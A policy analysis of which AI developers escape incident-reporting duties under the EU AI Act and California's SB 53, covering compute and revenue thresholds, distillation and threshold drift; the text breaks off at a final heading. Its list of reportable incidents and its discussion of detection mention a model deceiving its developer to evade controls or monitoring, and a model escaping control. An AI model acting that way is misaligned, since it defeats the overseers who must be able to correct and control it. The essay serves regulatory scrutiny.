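# Which AI developers the EU and California reporting rules miss, and how this distorts the picture of risk

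## How the EU and California collect reports from AI developers

Two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), require some AI developers to report to a government office on the dangers of their models and on accidents involving them. The AI Act covers AI in general, and only a few of its articles concern the companies that build large models. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, and its reporting rules concern catastrophic risk. European reports go to the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Californian reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

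Neither law covers everyone who makes or changes a capable model. Both apply to developers mainly based on how much computation they used in training, and both require more of some developers than of others. How much the two offices can learn therefore depends a good deal on which developers each law covers and what it requires of them.

### Training compute, open weights and fine-tuning

These models are very long lists of numbers, called weights, plus a recipe for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running a very large amount of text through the model and adjusting the weights after each portion to make the next prediction slightly better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations).

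To estimate the number of operations used to train a model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, then by six. The six comes from the roughly two operations per weight that each token takes to make the prediction and the four it takes to work out the corrections. A model that has 100 billion weights, uses all of them on every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations.

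That model would fall just above the EU's threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's top class. California's threshold is ten times higher. A "frontier model" there must exceed 10^26 operations, so the same developer would need over eight times the compute to reach it. California's codified definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also count the compute used in later work on the model. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on its first training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward) has a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have produced one.

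After training a model, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or put them online for anyone to download. A model with downloadable weights is called an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, and can also change it. The usual way to do this is fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, which uses a tiny fraction of the original compute. The result is called a derivative model, and anyone other than the original provider who makes one is a downstream modifier. Fine-tuning can teach a model medical vocabulary, but it can also make the model stop refusing dangerous requests.

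### What California asks for

SB 53 defines two classes of developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using more than 10^26 of their own computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This revenue threshold is consistent with the Legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies.

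Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
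- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The threshold for "catastrophic risk" is high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

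Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that can occur before anyone is harmed. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025, records that lawmakers had narrowed several categories to events that result in harm, to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable if the thief hurts no one with them.

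A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police, which need not be Cal OES. The report to Cal OES can be brief, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal that Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

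Only large frontier developers must file the second kind of report, which goes through the same portal. These companies often use a new model in-house for weeks or months before release, and they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable schedule." Earlier drafts of the law would have made such assessments public, but the enacted version keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them, along with incident reports, from California's Public Records Act.

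The remaining rules require developers to publish documents on their own websites rather than send them to Cal OES. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which thresholds it uses, how it secures unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers' reports must give a website, a means of contact, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, none of which concerns danger. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

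Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation and which only the Attorney General can seek.

### What the EU asks for

The AI Act places its duties on a "provider". *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, quotes the Act's definition of a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, "whether for payment or free of charge". A company that publishes its model's weights for free is therefore still covered. A company that keeps its model in-house can be covered too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the Union.

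Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The summary is public, but the provider keeps the technical documentation until the AI Office or a national authority requests it, so Article 53 is more a record-keeping rule than a reporting rule. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a table by the law firm Hogan Lovells, marks the first two duties as not applying to free, open-source models. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

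The most relevant reporting duty in the EU AI Act is in Article 55, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents. For these incidents, they must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the relevant information to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but the article sets no deadline in days.

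The EU's reporting deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that gives providers an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the deadline as two days if a model has caused, or is reasonably suspected to have caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days if it has seriously harmed someone's health, infringed fundamental rights, or badly damaged property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the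 incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also check the press, research papers and incident databases for events they might otherwise miss. A provider that has not signed must make the same report under Article 55, but has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The two laws have different triggers, so an event can be reportable in the EU but not in California. Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, knocks out a regional power grid for a day, causing $200 million of damage but no injuries. In the EU, a signatory would have two days to report this. In California, the developer would not have to report it unless the model also deceived the developer in the process, because nobody was hurt and the damage is too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

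The EU also has a separate route for reporting incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as biometrics. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus, directs some of those reports to the AI Office as well. The rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and they apply to the system rather than the underlying model.

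### Duties by class of actor

| Actor | Must publish or keep on file | Must send to government |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer (California) | Frontier AI framework; transparency report for each new frontier model, with summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
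| Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less (California) | Short transparency report for each new frontier model | The same incident reports; no internal-use summaries |
| Developer with no model above 10^26 operations (California) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (EU) | Public summary of training content; technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy | Notice to the Commission that the model qualifies; serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code); documentation on request |
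| Provider of any other general-purpose model (EU) | The same four items | Documentation on request; no incident reports |
| Provider of such a model under a free, open-source licence (EU) | Public summary of training content; copyright policy | No incident reports |
| Downstream modifier (both) | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

The last row has exceptions. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier generally becomes a provider itself if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In California, a modifier would need to use more than 10^26 operations of its own. For models below that threshold, SB 53 only encourages incident reporting, and only by frontier developers.

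### The dates

The EU's duties came first, applying since 2 August 2025 to models released from that day on, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office can now request technical documentation from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

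Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The AI Omnibus amended other parts of Article 111 but left this deadline unchanged. So for ten more months, a model from early 2025 can be in wide use in Europe while its provider has no enforceable duty to report incidents involving it.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Cal OES must review incident reports from frontier developers and may review those from the public. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must produce a similar annual summary of reports from whistleblowers at frontier developers, starting the same day. As of October 2026, Cal OES had not yet published its first report.

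By the same date, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether the state should change its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It took public comments until June 2026. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only recommend changes. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation.

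### Coverage gaps and other reasons for silence

A coverage gap is risk that a reporting channel misses because the actor has no duty to report it there. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and that model helps someone build a weapon, Cal OES may receive no report, without the company breaking any rule in SB 53. A covered company also has no duty under SB 53 to report an event that falls outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that hurts no one.

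An actor underreports when it has a duty to report but does not do so fully. A large frontier developer underreports, for example, if it discovers that its model has been deceiving its monitors, recognises the increased danger and files nothing. If it files on day 40, the report is merely late, and Cal OES still gets the information, though perhaps too late to act on it.

A developer can also publish a document on time but redact parts of it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows frontier developers to do this to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the character of the redactions and the reason for them, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The section does not require it to send the redacted passages to Cal OES.

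Fines, inspections and whistleblowers work on companies that conceal or delay required reports, but they do nothing about companies that owe no report. To learn about those companies, a government has to change the law's scope or find the information some other way.

### Four questions to ask of any actor

Whether an actor's risk will show up in the official picture comes down to four questions, best asked in this order:

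1. Is the actor inside the law?
2. Does this particular duty bind it?
3. Does its report reach the government body?
4. Does the report enter the published summary?

A coverage gap exists when an actor is outside the law, or is inside it but not subject to the duty in question. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes away its refusals will normally be outside both laws. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue is covered by SB 53 and must report incidents, but it does not have to send Cal OES a summary if its staff conclude that an unreleased model could escape their control. Similarly, in the EU, a provider whose model is below the systemic-risk class must document the model but does not have to report incidents involving it.

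Whether a report reaches the government body usually depends on whether the developer complies, with one legal exception. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to its own incident rules, even if the federal rule does not require any report to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would be fully compliant, but Cal OES might never see the incident.

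The public will see little of what even the best-covered companies report. A large frontier developer's internal-use summary won't appear in the annual Cal OES report, which covers only incidents. In the EU, Article 55 places incident information under the Act's confidentiality rules and doesn't provide for a public digest. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing notes, but that list doesn't cover incidents. California's report will count incidents, but it must be anonymous and aggregated, so a reader who finds a low number won't be able to tell which developers had no incidents to report and which were not required to report them.

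## Frontier developers below California's revenue threshold

In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer, but most of the law's reporting duties apply only if its revenue is also above $500 million. A company below that threshold can therefore build one of the most capable models in the world while reporting very little to the state. In the EU, any provider whose model falls in the systemic-risk class has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, whatever its revenue.

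### How the law counts revenue

SB 53's threshold is based on gross revenue, which is what a company earns from its business before costs. A laboratory that sells $600 million of subscriptions and loses $3 billion is therefore above the threshold. Revenue from any line of business counts, including those unrelated to AI. Money from investors isn't revenue under ordinary accounting, so a company can raise $5 billion by selling shares without getting closer to the threshold. The Act doesn't define "gross revenues", so there is some doubt about whether other income, such as research grants and donations, counts.

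A developer has to add its affiliates' revenue to its own. In the text that AGORA reproduces, affiliates are persons that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. This includes parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. An investor with a large minority stake counts only if the stake amounts to control, another term that the Act leaves undefined. "Person" in a statute normally includes individuals, so if one billionaire controls both an AI laboratory and a car maker, the car maker's sales should count towards the laboratory's total.

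The affiliates clause applies only to revenue. The compute threshold applies to what "the person" has used to train the model. A group that split one model's training between two subsidiaries could argue, though perhaps not convincingly, that neither was a frontier developer.

Lastly, the threshold applies to revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status in 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue. The "annualised revenue" that start-ups announce, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, does not count.

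### Hard cases

These rules are easy to apply to most companies, but they give odd results for some. The companies in this section are invented, and each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations unless otherwise noted.

A frontier developer that raises $4 billion and employs 300 researchers stays below the revenue threshold for as long as it sells nothing, however much it spends on training. If it also keeps its model in-house, it doesn't even have to publish the short transparency report. That duty begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, and lending it to outside evaluators doesn't count. The only risk a developer like this creates comes from internal use, but it doesn't have to send the internal-use summary. Cal OES would hear from it only after a critical safety incident.

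A laboratory could earn $60 million in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026, passing the $500 million mark in June 2026. It would remain in the lighter class until 31 December, and in that time it could release several models with only a short report on each. On 1 January 2027 it would become a large frontier developer, and the Act gives no grace period for writing a framework. The gap is temporary, but it comes when the number of people using the laboratory's models is growing fastest. Likewise, a company whose sales collapse keeps the heavier duties until the end of the year.

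The revenue test is harder to apply to a takeover. Suppose that in June 2026 an industrial group with $15 billion in 2025 revenue buys a laboratory with $90 million in annual revenue. On one reading, the group's 2025 revenue counts because the group is now an affiliate, so the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer on the day the deal closes. On another, the two companies did not "collectively" have any revenue in 2025 because they were unrelated then, so the laboratory becomes one only in January 2027. The first reading seems more natural, because the definition includes the developer's affiliates without specifying when they must have become affiliates, but the text is ambiguous. The same question arises when a group sells its laboratory. If only current affiliates count, the laboratory could drop into the class with lighter duties on the day of the sale, even though its models and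 staff are the same.

By contrast, a retailer with $20 billion in sales and no AI products becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, because the definition covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model. In *More on SB 53*, a critique written shortly before the final vote, Neil Chilson (2025) cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, worries that the law will discourage such companies from building their own models. He concedes, though, that they will almost certainly license someone else's model whatever the law says, because it is much cheaper. A company that licenses and customises a model without using more than 10^26 operations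 of its own isn't a frontier developer.

A bank with $10 billion in revenue could pay an independent laboratory with $30 million in revenue to train a frontier model for it. The laboratory would be below the threshold, and the bank, though above it, would on the face of it not have trained anything. Chilson mentions this kind of outsourcing as a general problem with size thresholds. California could reasonably reply that a customer who orders and pays for a training run has "initiated" it. Until a court or the Attorney General takes a position, though, the bank's lawyers could plausibly advise that nobody has to send Cal OES a risk summary.

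### What smaller frontier developers still owe

Some provisions of SB 53 bind every frontier developer, but most bind only the large ones, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Other descriptions of the law often leave the impression that smaller developers report nothing. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarizes it as a law that reaches companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) told lawmakers in a joint letter that the bill covered powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Chilson makes the same claim at one point, but later describes the exemption more accurately, as one from the law's "most prescriptive obligations".

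A start-up with a frontier model must report critical safety incidents on the same deadlines as the largest company in the industry. It must also publish a short transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. It can include this report in the model card, a document that developers often publish with a release.

Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They may not punish a covered employee for warning the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must tell these employees about their rights, and a court can award attorney's fees to one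 who sues successfully.

The whistleblower rule is the only way California might learn, before an incident, that a smaller developer's unreleased model is dangerous. For this rule, the Act defines catastrophic risk more broadly, to cover any of the developer's foundation models and not just those above 10^26 operations. But the rule is a poor substitute for regular reports, because it depends on one person's willingness to go to the Attorney General, and a laboratory of 40 people may not have anyone whose job fits the rule's definition of a protected employee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also notes that late amendments removed the protection for contractors, so an outside tester who found the problem would not be covered.

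Smaller frontier developers are exempt from almost all the requirements concerning risk before something goes wrong. They don't have to produce a framework, include risk summaries in their transparency reports or send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use. They also don't have to set up the anonymous internal channel that large frontier developers must provide for employees' concerns.

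Suppose a laboratory's own tests suggest that its new model could give expert-level help in making a pathogen. It adds some safeguards, uses the model in-house for four months and then releases it. If the laboratory had $510 million in revenue last year, it owes Cal OES a summary of any assessment it made of the risk from that in-house use, and on release it has to publish a summary of its tests and their results. If it had $490 million, the state gets nothing, and the public learns the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses.

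### Why the incident duty is weaker for smaller developers

California law requires frontier developers both above and below the revenue threshold to report incidents, but there is reason to expect less reporting from those below it.

The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A large frontier developer has to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it has to comply with that framework. A smaller developer has no duty to look for incidents. This matters little for a disaster that makes the news, but it matters a lot for the one kind of incident that can occur before anyone is harmed, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. To discover this, a company needs monitoring that can catch a model trying to avoid it. To decide whether the incident is reportable, the company also has to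 judge whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which is difficult if it has never assessed its catastrophic risk. A smaller developer could therefore comply fully with the law and report nothing, because it didn't know there was anything to report.

The other reason is enforcement, since only large frontier developers face the Act's civil penalty. A smaller frontier developer that discovers an incident and hides it has broken the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The Act describes its duties as cumulative with those under other laws, so the state might be able to sue under another statute. Still, a company has less reason to report an incident when the Act sets no penalty for hiding it.

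Smaller developers won't necessarily ignore the rule. Most companies obey most laws, and a start-up that hopes to raise money or sell to large customers has good reason not to conceal a serious accident. But if Cal OES receives no incident reports from smaller developers, that will be weak evidence that there weren't any incidents.

The EU's rules fill part of this gap if a low-revenue laboratory puts its model on the European market, but the laboratory then reports to Brussels and not to Cal OES. The rules don't cover a laboratory that sells nothing and doesn't release its model, unless they apply to the way it uses the model internally.

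### How the threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million

The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. The bill's predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, based its financial threshold on training cost instead of revenue, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics feared that a fixed threshold would become obsolete, catching routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Newsom's veto message also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 targeted.

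When SB 53 reached the Assembly privacy committee in July 2025, it had no financial threshold. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill included a finding that this compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. If that was true, a separate financial threshold was hardly necessary. The enacted law omits this finding.

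The committee's amendments added a requirement of more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to the committee's July analysis, the purpose was to avoid undue burdens on smaller start-ups. The analysis notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. It also presents the change as a response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert panel that Newsom convened after the veto. The panel had written that training compute was an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate and might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter.

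This was an odd use of the panel's report. The panel had doubts about compute, but it also specifically cautioned against thresholds based on the properties of the developer. It gave two reasons: many small entities can develop influential and potentially risky models, and a company-wide measure may cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. The trade groups quoted this passage in their September letter. The first reason applies directly to SB 53, but the second has less force because a firm that is only exploring AI won't use 10^26 operations.

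The September amendments raised the figure to $500 million and counted affiliates' revenue toward it. The July wording had counted only the revenue of "the person" who trained the model, which would have let a rich group stay below the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. The committee's September analysis lists the higher figure among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of mandatory audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It gives no separate argument for choosing $500 million over, say, $200 million. The three trade groups don't seem to have been asking for the higher figure, since they object in their letter to having any size threshold.

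In July, the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", so a company below the revenue threshold had none. In September, lawmakers split the definition in two and gave developers below the threshold some duties too.

| Developer's revenue in the preceding year (model above 10^26 operations) | July 2025 version, after the committee's amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | Nothing | Incident reports; short transparency report |
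| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | All the bill's duties | Incident reports; short transparency report |
| Over $500 million | All the bill's duties | All the Act's duties |

The claim that smaller developers report nothing was correct for the July bill, and some of the people repeating it may not know that the bill changed. The September version greatly reduces coverage of developers in the middle row and modestly increases it for those in the top row. Which effect is bigger depends on how many developers are in each row, and nobody has published a count. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate agreed to the final version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8.

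### Chilson's objection and the case for the threshold

Chilson's main objection is that a developer's revenue is irrelevant if lawmakers are worried about what its model can do, because a 10^26-operation model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." He thinks the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, included the carve-out to build a coalition, not as a principled approach to risk. He also makes the usual economic objections to size thresholds: they impose different costs on companies doing the same thing, and they give growing firms a reason to stop just short of the line, as French firms do at fifty employees.

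Chilson thinks the risks are small and that SB 53's costs exceed its benefits for developers of every size, so he isn't asking for the law to cover more companies. But the inconsistency he points to is real, and anyone who takes catastrophic risk much more seriously than he does should find it more troubling.

Defenders of the threshold usually cite burden and capacity. In its letter supporting the bill, reproduced in the committee's analysis, Anthropic praises the exemptions for smaller companies on the grounds that these companies are less likely to develop powerful models and shouldn't bear unnecessary burdens. Chilson partly agrees, writing that compliance programmes are expensive and that exempting smaller firms may stop the law from protecting incumbents from competition. The Act treats the threshold as a measure of resources, not risk. When the California Department of Technology considers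 updating the definition of a large frontier developer, its task is to ensure that the term applies to "well-resourced" developers.

Small companies are generally less likely to build powerful models, but this half of Anthropic's argument doesn't apply to frontier developers below the threshold, which by definition have already trained such a model or started to. Only the argument about burden is left, and its strength depends on the duty.

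For the full framework it has some force. A framework has to cover ten subjects, and the company then has to live by what it wrote or face a penalty. That could take up a good part of a small team's time. For the internal-use summaries the argument is much weaker. The Act asks only for a summary of "any assessment" that the developer has made, on a schedule that the developer can propose, so a company that has already done the assessment would spend perhaps a few days a year on it. (There is one complication. If a company only has to report the assessments it makes, it can avoid reporting by not making any. A duty that covered summaries but not frameworks might teach some start-ups not to look.)

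Revenue is also a poor measure of a frontier developer's resources. If a training run above 10^26 operations costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as the July bill's finding implied, then any company that can pay for one can also pay someone to write a summary. A laboratory with $4 billion in the bank and no sales is well-resourced but falls below the revenue threshold. The revenue test would make more sense if training became cheap enough for companies with modest means to cross the compute threshold, because there would then be small frontier developers to protect. But there would also be more of them, with less money for safety work, and the state would know less about their models.

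The worry that the threshold discourages growth seems overstated here. A company that held its revenue at $499 million to avoid writing a framework would give up sales worth far more than the framework costs. Even the maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. Unlike French firms near fifty employees, frontier developers near that revenue don't face costs that are large relative to their size.

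The Legislature found in the Act that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Chilson reads this as a near-admission that the exemption is provisional, and advises firms that rely on it to plan for losing it. But the Act does not lower the threshold as the risk grows. A July provision would have required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature, with a proposal, if the office found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The enacted law has no such requirement, only an annual review by the Department of Technology.

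### New York and Illinois

Other states could cover developers below California's revenue threshold by setting different thresholds. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, identifies New York and Illinois as the other states that have enacted frontier AI oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

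The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Under that rule, the laboratory with $4 billion and no sales would have had to give the state a safety framework once it had spent that much on training. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments, and the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, as California's does. New York gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours against California's 15 days, but the two states now exempt much the same companies from explaining their risks in advance.

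The California working group considered setting thresholds by monetary cost but found this difficult to calibrate across developers, because two companies can pay very different amounts for the same computation. A developer that owns its chips, for instance, has to decide how much of their purchase price to charge to each training run. Revenue is easier to audit, and companies already calculate it for their tax returns. But errors in measuring spending would mostly affect companies near the threshold, whereas the revenue test leaves out a company that has spent billions and sold nothing.

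CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. For a low-revenue laboratory, each state's threshold matters more than this consensus. Illinois would add information about such a laboratory only if its heavier duties started at a lower revenue figure than California's, or depended on something else, such as the laboratory's spending. If a third state adopted the same $500 million test, large frontier developers would report to another office, but smaller ones would still not have to explain their risks to anyone.

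## Capable models trained below the computing thresholds

A developer normally doesn't have to report incidents if its model was trained with no more than 10^26 operations (in California) or 10^25 (in the EU), whatever the model can do. Both laws therefore rest on the assumption that training a model with dangerous capabilities takes a lot of computation.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is evidence against that assumption. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used to train published models, estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of California's threshold and 3% short of the EU's. Yet on one set of hacking tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

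### Why a smaller training run can be enough

Better algorithms are one reason that capable models can fall below the thresholds. The rule of thumb given earlier counts only the weights that a model uses on each token. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens. If it uses every weight on every token, training takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and California treats it as a frontier model. If each token passes through only 50 billion of the weights, training takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. The second model would be somewhat weaker than the first, but usually much stronger than an ordinary 50-billion-weight model trained with the same number of operations. Cleaner training text and better ways of adjusting the weights also let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

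Larger training runs don't reliably produce better models, either. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, was met with disappointment, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication he believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

Another reason is distillation, training a small model (the "student") on the outputs of a larger one (the "teacher"). The teacher's answers are cleaner and more informative than most text on the internet, so the student learns more from each token. Suppose a teacher that uses a trillion weights per token writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions. Generating them takes 2 × 10^24 operations, at about two operations per weight. Training a student with 100 billion weights on those solutions takes another 6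 × 10^23. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, even if the teacher took 5 × 10^26 to train.

Neither law appears to count the teacher's training towards the student's total. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's count as including later changes to the same model, but a student is a new model. The AI Act's recitals do count compute used to generate synthetic data, so the EU would probably include the 2 × 10^24 operations in this example, but the student would still be well below the threshold.

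Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was trained partly on a larger model's outputs, illustrates how much computation this method can save. Epoch estimates that its training took 4.3 × 10^23 operations, while GPT-4's took 2.1 × 10^25, about 49 times as many. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, Gemma 2 9B scored about 120 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 about 122, with overlapping margins of error. A model trained this way can be weaker than its score suggests on tasks unlike those the larger model demonstrated, but this does little to reduce the risk if the larger model demonstrated hacking.

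Finally, a developer or user can get better results from a model by using more compute when it runs. A model that reasons at length before it answers, tries a task many times, or works for hours as an agent will often succeed where a single quick answer would fail. Neither threshold counts this compute. An agent run of 100 million tokens on a model that uses 100 billion weights takes roughly 2 × 10^19 operations, so it would take about half a million such runs to reach the EU's training threshold.

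### How fast the thresholds drift

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log(10) / log(r) years. If it falls threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, this will take about 1.3 years.

| Years from now | Operations needed, falling 3 times a year | Operations needed, falling 6 times a year |
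|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Epoch's figures allow a rough check on these rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train instead of 2.1 × 10^25, and scored 133 on the ECI against 126 for the first version of GPT-4. It therefore used 6.4 times less compute for a higher score, which is a reduction of at least 2.8 times per year. This compares only one pair of models, and the compute figure for GPT-4 is an estimate, but a threefold reduction per year doesn't look too high.

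According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The compute needed for a capability that first appears in a run of that size would fall below California's threshold in about 18 months at the slower rate of decline and 11 months at the faster one.

Compute thresholds can still be useful because the largest training runs tend to reach new capabilities first. Governments can learn about a dangerous capability from covered developers before others reproduce it with less compute, even if the thresholds miss those later models.

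I would put more weight on this if the first and tenth models carried the same risk, but they often don't.

The developer of the first model to reach a given capability usually keeps it on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and block accounts. If the tenth model to reach it is open-weight, nobody can do either, and a report about the first does not cover who is using the tenth. The report is also useful as a warning about the tenth model only if there is enough time between the two for someone to act on it.

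### How many models are above each threshold

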